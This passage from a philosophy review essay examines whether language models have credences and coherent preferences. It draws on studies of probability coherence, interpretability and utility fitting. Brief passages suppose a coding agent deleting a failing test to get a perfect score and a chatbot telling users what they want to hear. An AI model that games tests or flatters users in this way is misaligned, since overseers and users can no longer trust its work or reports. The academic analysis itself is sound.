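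To illustrate step 4, suppose that most texts on the subject repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that represented the wall as visible would predict these texts well, so its false representation would serve its purpose. But a model usually needs a fairly accurate picture of the world to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, which a model can predict more easily if it represents some physics. Hofweber and colleagues accept that accuracy may help, but regard it as only a means to good prediction.

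This reply seems to apply to human beliefs too. Natural selection favoured them because they helped people survive and have children, and truth was only a means to that. If a means could never become a standard, truth wouldn't be the standard for human beliefs either. A defender of step 4 therefore needs a reason to treat prediction differently from survival.

The best-known way to reward truth is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a second program that scores answers, and the scores guide further changes to the model. Hofweber and colleagues mention that developers could instead use a camera to make the model's states respond to what is in front of the camera, or train the model on text chosen because it is true. They insist on that reason for choosing the text, because text that merely happened to be true wouldn't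 change the purpose of the training.

Two companies could train identical programs on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is cheap. If having beliefs depends on the purpose of the training, only the first company's model would have them, even if the two models were identical. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use a similar example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* against the view that a model's words get their meaning from its developers' intentions. They find it odd that only one of two identical models should produce meaningful text, and it seems just as odd that only one should have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that purposes often depend on history, as the function of a heart does. But then someone who knew exactly how a model worked would still have to find out why it was built before calling it irrational.

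Another difficulty is that language models learn from writers who often contradict one another, while people learn from a world without contradictions. When a model contradicts itself, it may be violating a norm of rationality, or it may be accurately predicting inconsistent text. To tell which, Hofweber and colleagues propose training new models on partly artificial text whose contradictions experimenters can measure. In an experiment of this kind, they found that a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms have some effect on models, but we would expect the same result from a model that had only learned to predict its text.

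### Measuring a model's credences

The laws of probability can apply to a model only if it has credences. The probabilities it gives to tokens aren't credences, because they concern which words will come next. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model whether p is the case, and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". Call the total as(p), and let ds(p) be the total for all the ways it could disagree. The model's credence in p is then

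cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the question is whether Canberra has more than 400,000 inhabitants. The model gives 0.60 to answers that agree, 0.15 to answers that disagree, and 0.25 to replies that do neither, such as an apology for not knowing. Its credence is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8

Dividing by the sum prevents the apologies from lowering the credence. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it does", so that they can ask separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

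If the model is then asked whether Canberra has 400,000 inhabitants or fewer, and it gives probability 0.21 to agreeing and 0.49 to disagreeing, its credence is 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.3. The two credences add up to 1.1, which breaks the laws of probability. The definition is meant to allow this, since otherwise no model could have incoherent credences. By the accuracy argument, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would be more accurate whatever the population of Canberra is.

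But the model may just be inclined to say yes. Its answers would then depend on this tendency as well as on its beliefs, and an observer would have to infer both from one number. He had the same problem with the woman who chose £15 over a ticket that paid £100 if it rained. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition captures only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

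The definition also needs adjusting for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the first token is then little evidence of their credence. An observer could instead collect a hundred complete answers to the question about Canberra. If 60 agreed, 15 disagreed and 25 did neither, he would again estimate the credence at 0.8.

Researchers have begun to test models against the laws of probability. One consequence of these laws is the law of total probability:

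P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that coherence with this law varied about 4.5-fold across seven leading models. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was inaccurate, and it was unrelated to how long the model reasoned. This fits the claim that coherence matters for a system that is supposed to be accurate, but it doesn't show that the purpose of the system's states is to be accurate.

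### Truth or approval?

People who rate a model's answers can only reward the ones they believe to be true, so if they share a mistake, they will reward the model for repeating it. Hofweber and colleagues compare this problem to the old worry that perception connects us only to how things appear. However, raters may also prefer an answer because it flatters them, whereas eyes don't work better by showing people what they want to see. When raters know the truth and want to hear it, a model that has learned to win approval will give the same answers as one that has learned to be truthful.

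Some training doesn't depend on a rater's approval. Developers can reward a model for solving a maths problem correctly, or for writing a program that passes a set of tests, though a faulty program may pass if the tests are incomplete. So the claim that training rewards truth is better supported for maths and code than for history or politics.

Even a model that seeks approval would need some accurate beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a chatbot whose answers vary between conversations because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. To achieve that goal, it would have to represent correctly what each user wants to hear. If accuracy can become a standard because it is a means to a goal, the norms would apply to those representations, although we could no longer infer what the chatbot believed about Canberra from its tendency to say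 yes. The worry about approval is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of credence than to the claim that the norms apply.

### What counts as evidence for a model?

Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for changing one's mind, such as Bayes' rule, do not yet apply to language models. People get evidence through perception or by learning from others, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Developers can change a model's beliefs from outside, but then the model isn't responding to a reason.

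The philosopher David Chalmers describes such a change in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers altered part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't call the change itself irrational, because it was something that happened to the model. They could still criticise the resulting mismatch, because consistency is required however the model reached its present state.

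Hofweber and colleagues' view of evidence fits a model that answers questions from memory. It fits much less well the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, which can browse the web, edit files, run tests on their code and try again if the tests fail. Suppose an agent expects its program to put a list in alphabetical order, but the program returns the list in the wrong order. This output is evidence against what the agent expected, and the agent would be making a mistake if it carried on as though the program worked. An agent that searches the web also learns from other people's reports, which Hofweber and colleagues count as evidence when humans receive them.

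Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's related argument that a person believes something only if she can revise it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so it might seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. For example, after reading the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, a model can work out that it should give Marie Curie's nationality next. They also cite research in which GPT-2, an early language model, learned from examples in roughly the way an ideal Bayesian would. A model may forget what it learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too.

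So it is reasonable to apply norms of updating to current agents, at least within a single task. But it can be hard to tell whether an agent has updated. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user writes that the year is 1850, and the model then says that nobody has reached the South Pole, it may have changed its belief about the date, or it may only be playing a role. Whether it had enough evidence matters only if it changed its belief.

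### Is behaviour enough?

Interpretivists ask only whether beliefs, desires and intentions explain a model's behaviour well, whatever its training was for. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is accurate, applies in a wide range of circumstances, and makes predictions that are easy to work out. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it had beliefs, but its list of stock replies would still explain its remarks better, including its mistakes.

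Suppose we tell a current model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It might answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle we could derive this answer from the model's weights, but the calculation would be far too long to follow. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and knows what such professors usually do. Even if it invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the hypothesis would no longer help us predict them. A model that was this inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs.

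Lederman and Mahowald also argue from the way models invent names. If someone asks for a story that gives Robespierre a new name, a model may call him "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory of names, a speaker can introduce a new name only by intending it to refer to someone, so if "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, that is some evidence that the model has intentions. They admit that a critic could deny that the name refers to anyone.

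Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They argue that language models represent the world, but think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents seem to have such dispositions, since they often write a plan and then follow it. However, users set the agents' goals, many agents remember nothing from earlier sessions, and different stages of training may give them conflicting dispositions. The first objection is weak, because an employee can want to finish a job her manager gave her. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer.

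People are unstable in this way too, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem showed. Psychologists concluded that wording affects people's preferences, not that the students who answered it had none. Instability would be a stronger objection if it affected nearly everything a model did. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

A model may also seem inconsistent because we have mistaken several subjects for one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation thread, rather than to the underlying model. If so, a chatbot that recommends tea in one conversation and coffee in another is no more inconsistent than two people with different tastes. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) attributes a mind to the character in the conversation and denies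 that the model behind it has one.

These views disagree about some cases, such as when a service switches models in the middle of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) says that Chalmers would count one individual before and after the switch, but it favors identifying individuals with the separate instances that make up the thread. If the chatbot contradicts itself across the switch, Chalmers's view implies that one individual has changed its mind, while the paper's view implies that one individual has disagreed with another.

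Researchers who test for coherence have to make a similar choice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's answers to separate prompts as estimates of a single set of credences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing the model only within one assigned role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its probabilities in different roles should agree.

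### Looking inside

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, using their internal workings as well as their behaviour. He calls this project propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system that is using the concepts of killing and of human beings may be representing that people will be killed or that they won't, and either could be a goal or a prediction.

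Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which would record a system's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. This is a version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts about Karl, while Chalmers would start from a system's computations and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers with access to a model can record every step it takes, whereas nobody could collect all the facts about Karl's brain.

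Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activity to correspond to a different board, the model's moves changed to suit the new board. The activity therefore carried information about the board, and that information helped determine the model's moves.

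Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend such methods to goals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that the methods can even identify beliefs. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Either acceptance or belief would guide what she says in court, but a belief would persist after she went home. Friedman and Duede argue that we have to see what a model does in many contexts to tell whether it believes something or only accepts it. This is a good reason to combine probes with behavioural evidence, which Chalmers's project allows.

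### Quasi-beliefs

Many people deny that a language model could really believe anything, perhaps because they think belief requires consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretivists define belief the same way. They offer the definition as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what his new word means.

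The term "quasi-belief" is useful in practice. A programmer may want to know whether an agent quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or Windows, because the answer helps predict which commands it will use. She can ask this without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Chalmers thinks that a model can be inconsistent on some subjects and still have quasi-beliefs about others, as long as enough of its behaviour is consistent.

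The definition of quasi-belief doesn't settle whether rational norms apply. A model with two contradictory quasi-beliefs is harder to predict, but it doesn't follow that the model ought to give one up, unless quasi-beliefs are also supposed to be true. Someone who wants to criticise the model still needs an argument like that of Hofweber and colleagues, or a reason to think its quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

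Chalmers also proposes a broader class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Those interested in belief itself may want a more demanding notion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for belief, from supplemented versions that add conditions, for example to exclude thermometers. It concludes that every viable version attributes beliefs and desires to language agents.

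### Two objections

Suppose a coding agent finds that its program fails a test and deletes the test. One interpreter says the agent wants a working program and believes the test was faulty. Another says it wants a perfect test score and knows the program is broken. Both interpretations make sense of what the agent did, but its user could trust it only if the first is correct.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that this kind of problem threatens thought logging. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit an agent equally well, the log has no single series of thoughts to record, and its contents depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints, such as ideal rationality, that are strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

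Assuming that the coding agent is ideally rational wouldn't help the interpreter choose between the two accounts, because the agent would be acting rationally under both. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we can even describe a system as perfectly rational by saying that it wants only to do whatever it does. The assumption also rules out interpretations in which the agent has made an ordinary mistake. It would be more useful to gather more evidence, such as whether the agent also deletes tests that are obviously correct, or whether it has an internal state that also occurs in other cases where it finds a faulty test. The interpreter will still have to assume something about which goals are likely. He can't assume that a model wants what people want, but he may know what its developers rewarded. If two accounts still fit the evidence, the log could record only what they have in common, as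 Lewis suggested for Karl.

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how such impressive models can behave in ways that seem so irrational. Social scientists have long faced a similar question about the strange practices of other cultures, and have developed pragmatic, pluralist approaches in response. Browning and Theunissen recommend these approaches, which they think can help us recognise when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

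Language models used to have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Its mistake is more like misreading a blurred sign than reasoning badly, so an interpreter might be wrong to conclude from it that the model can't count or has confused beliefs about spelling.

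Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss a mistake that people share with early or small models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both often answer "two", although it was Noah who built the Ark. The models seem to have matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking every part of it. We don't conclude from this mistake that people have no beliefs about Noah, so the mistake alone can't show that models have none. We can give a non-rational explanation of one answer and still explain most of the others by beliefs. But if most of a model's behaviour needed a non-rational explanation, its beliefs would explain little.

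### Must the model already reason?

Hofweber and colleagues think we have to decide whether the norms apply before we can ask whether a model reasons, because in reasoning, earlier steps rationally support later ones. On their view, the norms apply because the model's states aim at truth, which they could do even if the model never drew a conclusion. This avoids the circularity of having to assume that something reasons in order to find out what it believes. But aiming at truth can't be enough. If an instrument's two temperature dials disagree, it is faulty but not irrational. The states must also help produce further beliefs or actions, as the Othello model's representation of the board helped produce its moves.

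Lederman and Mahowald's account of interpretivism requires even less of a system, which only has to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. It needs no particular inner states, and it doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent. This makes it hard to exclude Block's machine. The machine's supposed beliefs would explain its remarks much better than its list of stored conversations, which would be far too long to help anyone predict what it says.

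Chalmers takes a position between these views. He expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, at least roughly, in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is plausibly part of what beliefs and desires are. He treats recording a system's reasons as a possible extension of thought logging, so a log could show that a model had certain attitudes without showing that it reached any of them by reasoning.

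Before holding a model responsible for its inferences, Boghossian would also require that it take its premises to support its conclusion. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about whether models follow norms or only conform to them. They tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". G. E. Moore first discussed the puzzle that such sentences could be true but nobody can sensibly assert them. Overall, the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than contradictions, as people do.

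The models' judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. In one version, a pupil called Robin has to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and comment on it, so she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. This raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the corresponding changes were only 6 and 15 points.

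Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they would say in various situations. The models answered that if they had evidence that something was true but believed it was false, they would say only that it was false. But when they had to work out another speaker's situation, they allowed that someone in the same position might say "It is true, but I don't believe it." They apparently didn't judge the sentence by when they would say it themselves. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

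This suggests that the models conformed to the norm against asserting such sentences without following it. But it doesn't show that they weren't reasoning, because they may have been applying a rule they remembered about Moore's paradox, as a philosophy student might in an exam.

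## Do the choices of language models form a rational pattern?

A researcher asks a language model whether it would rather receive a kayak or have global poverty fall by 10%, then asks again with the options reversed, and repeats this for hundreds of other pairs. If the answers are consistent, the model may have a single set of preferences. Otherwise, it may have several internally consistent sets that guide its answers at different times, or the answers may be artefacts of how the questions were asked, such as which option came first.

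### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out the method that most later experiments use or criticise. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model picked each outcome. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent.

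To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a theory that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. On this theory, the utility of an outcome varies at random around an average, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Suppose the variation follows a bell curve, μ(x) is the average utility of x, and σ²(x) is its variance, which measures how widely it varies. Then

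P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version in which σ is 1 for every outcome, so we divide by √2.

Suppose a model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak 92% of the time, and the kayak over the parrot 76% of the time. Since Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92 and Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76,

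μ(poverty) − μ(kayak) = 1.41 × √2 ≈ 2

μ(kayak) − μ(parrot) = 0.71 × √2 ≈ 1

The zero point is arbitrary, so we can give the parrot a utility of 0, the kayak 1 and the fall in poverty 3. We haven't yet used the comparison between the fall in poverty and the parrot. Given these utilities, the model should pick the fall in poverty with probability Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98. If it does, one ranking plus noise fits all three frequencies. But if it picks the parrot 76% of the time, its choices form a cycle, and no utilities fit them.

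Researchers fit the utilities to the model's choices on some pairs of outcomes and test them on other pairs. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and researchers predict the choices using only an average utility and a variance for each outcome. The method can therefore fail, unlike giving a utility of 1 to whatever someone did.

However, the gap between two of these utilities measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over the other, which may not match how much more it wants that outcome. A model that always picks two parrots over one would have a large gap between the two utilities, even if it hardly cared about the second parrot.

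### Does coherence rise with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more definite preferences, and that the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Larger models were also less likely to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

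They also tested whether the utilities behaved as expected utility theory requires. In our example, an even chance of the kayak or the fall in poverty should have a utility of 2, halfway between 1 and 3. They found the utility of each lottery by having the models compare it with other outcomes. The larger the model, the closer the lottery's utility was to the average of the prizes' utilities. This is informative because the fitting method doesn't assume expected utility. The same trend appeared when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results favour the view that large models have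 one set of preferences.

But most of these questions were about hypothetical outcomes, so the answers had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In separate experiments, each model chose between questions to answer, between pieces of professional work, and between a short and a long version of the same job. Models picked the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

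Wang and colleagues also found fewer circles in more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circles was −0.67. But several models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, and this habit produces circles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the professional work, and the latter could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures are reasonable for judging how reliable a model is. But a model that picks the first option regardless of its content is like the student who always took the card on the left, and we can't infer its preferences from its circles. The results support the view that capable models have a single set of preferences, but some of the apparent gain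 in coherence may just be a weaker habit of choosing by position.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. A ladder might start with a treatment that slightly slows a fatal disease and end with one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model should pick each version over a given statement at least as often as it picks the worse versions. Rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 would pass, but the model fails if the rate drops at any step up the ladder.

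Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the curves passed. Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it reasoned before answering. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than the largest:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every model size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent.

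When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model could prefer a treatment to an unrelated statement, prefer a better treatment to the first one, and yet prefer the statement to the better treatment. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these reversals, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time.

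The pass rate is a crude measure, though. A curve that rises steeply but has one tiny dip fails, while a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat curves on average. At the other extreme, a version of GLM-4.5 with only pre-training passed just 10.1% of the time, although a statistical test found an upward trend in 87.4% of its curves. Across all the models, a version's position on its ladder helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back. These results suggest that the models have a rough ranking, which the wording of particular comparisons disturbs, rather than no ranking. They are good evidence against the claim that scale alone makes preferences coherent.

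### One ranking or several?

Random disturbances should make a model less consistent without producing any particular pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for patterns in the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 jokes by funniness, 50 American cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. They also compared 50 people by choosing who a runaway car should hit.

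Chawla and colleagues tested whether models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The model with the kayak satisfies this condition, because it picks the fall in poverty over the parrot 98% of the time, and the larger of its other two frequencies is 92%. The condition always holds if there is one ranking and the noise is the same for every item.

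The models broke the condition in nearly every task by more than such noise could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would rather sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

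This doesn't yet refute the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The formula gives

P(x over y) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

P(y over z) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

P(x over z) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69

The last number is below 0.84, so these choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ranking. But GPT-OSS 20B's circle is harder to explain this way. The formula implies that the outcome with the higher average utility is chosen more than half the time, however noisy the utilities are, so a circle is impossible.

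Switching between several rankings can produce circular preferences, as with the imaginary subject who ranked three options differently in different sessions. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, with some noise in each. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the dilemmas. People's answers to the same dilemmas also came from several rankings. The most common gave priority to children and pregnant women, and another gave priority to doctors and executives.

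Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", which it may have acquired from millions of writers with incompatible values. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but the models also seemed to have several rankings of city sizes, where only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the most common one. This looks more like confusion about Denver than several points of view. The results favour several sets of preferences for some models and subjects, and only one for others. Where there seem to be several, they may reflect confusion about the items instead of different values.

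Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for either view. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, among them physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. There were six groups of examples, from most to least severe, and each model saw every group in two orders, which makes 60 sets of choices in all. Wasson and colleagues tested each set in three ways:

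- In 60% of the sets, one ranking predicted the model's more likely choice in every pair.
- In 13%, the model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair.
- In 22%, the probabilities could have come from a mixture of rankings.

The first figure is better than it looks, because a model that answered at random would produce a ranking only about once in 400 sets. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible patterns of choice, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking.

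The figure for mixtures counts against both earlier accounts. Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.9, y over z with probability 0.9, and x over z with probability 0.6. It clearly ranks x first, y second and z third, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1 that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to human choices, so no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. The noisy utilities of Mazeika and colleagues can't produce them either, because they put the outcomes in a definite order each time, which makes them a mixture of rankings too. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted may therefore predict choices better than a single ranking does without describing them accurately.

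The order of the options mattered even more. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and second from last after it, and most of the other principles changed places too. Grok's answers look very much like those of a model that simply picks the first option. If the questions always list the principles in the same order, such a model will appear to have a perfect ranking, and reversing the order will turn that ranking upside down.

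Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the tests for a single ranking and for a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Averaging over the two orders is standard practice and removes a constant bias towards one position, but it can also create a stable ranking that guides no single answer. This result favours the artefact reading, at least for models that answer immediately. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities from the first token of each answer, before any reasoning.

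### Prices and gambles

A model might answer one kind of question consistently and still contradict itself when asked in another way. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of what someone likes and asked what that person would pay.

Suppose a model says the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $550 for another. The first costs $300 and the second $380, so the person would gain $100 from the first and $170 from the second. If asked how much the price of the second flight could rise before the two were equally good, the model should answer $70. Ford and colleagues compared answers to these two kinds of question. They also checked whether the answer for flights A and C equalled the answer for A and B plus the answer for B and C.

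Large inconsistencies remained in all three kinds of example even when many answers to each question were averaged to cancel out random variation. The largest was between answers to the two kinds of question. No single utility function in dollars could reproduce the answers, which favours the artefact reading. People are inconsistent in a similar way when they choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a risky one. However, these questions were about what someone else would pay, so the inconsistency may lie in the models' estimates of a person's preferences rather than in any preferences of their own.

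*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested language models against four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models from several families satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. The paper concludes that models without reasoning often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality.

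They then studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in more detail. A typical question was whether to take $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, and the model nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Its utility was almost exactly proportional to money, and it used the stated probabilities without distorting them.

This is evidence that the model has one consistent set of preferences, but it could also give these answers by treating each question as an arithmetic problem. When the prompt told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. So the prompt can replace one pattern with another, which we would not expect if the model had a settled attitude to risk. Other models are less neutral about risk than this one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that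 every model it tested was averse to risk, some much more than others.

### Do the preferences affect anything else?

According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This matters more if the ranking influences what the model does when nobody asks it to compare lives.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preferences of five frontier models predict the advice they give. Each model first ranked 72 entities by comparing them in pairs. In separate conversations, the models were then asked which of two entities a user should donate to. Their recommendations closely matched their earlier preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when they liked the entities less.

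But the preferences hardly affected how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The largest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. These results suggest that a single, stable ranking guides the models' advice. But asking which charity deserves money is close to asking which one the model prefers, so agreement between the answers is less surprising than an effect on the models' work would have been.

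Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly by fitting utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, adds that most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving elephants over cockroaches. But the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far more than people from Western Europe.

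Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. They told the models that this was a competition and that if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better, without knowing what was at stake.

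If a model prefers one outcome to another, and believes that good writing will help bring about the one it prefers, we would expect it to write better for that outcome. But in 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, the judges chose the piece written for the preferred outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman also looked separately at each of the 28 combinations of model and task, and found no reliable improvement in any of them.

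This would mean little if the models were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Wins for the changed version |
|---|---|
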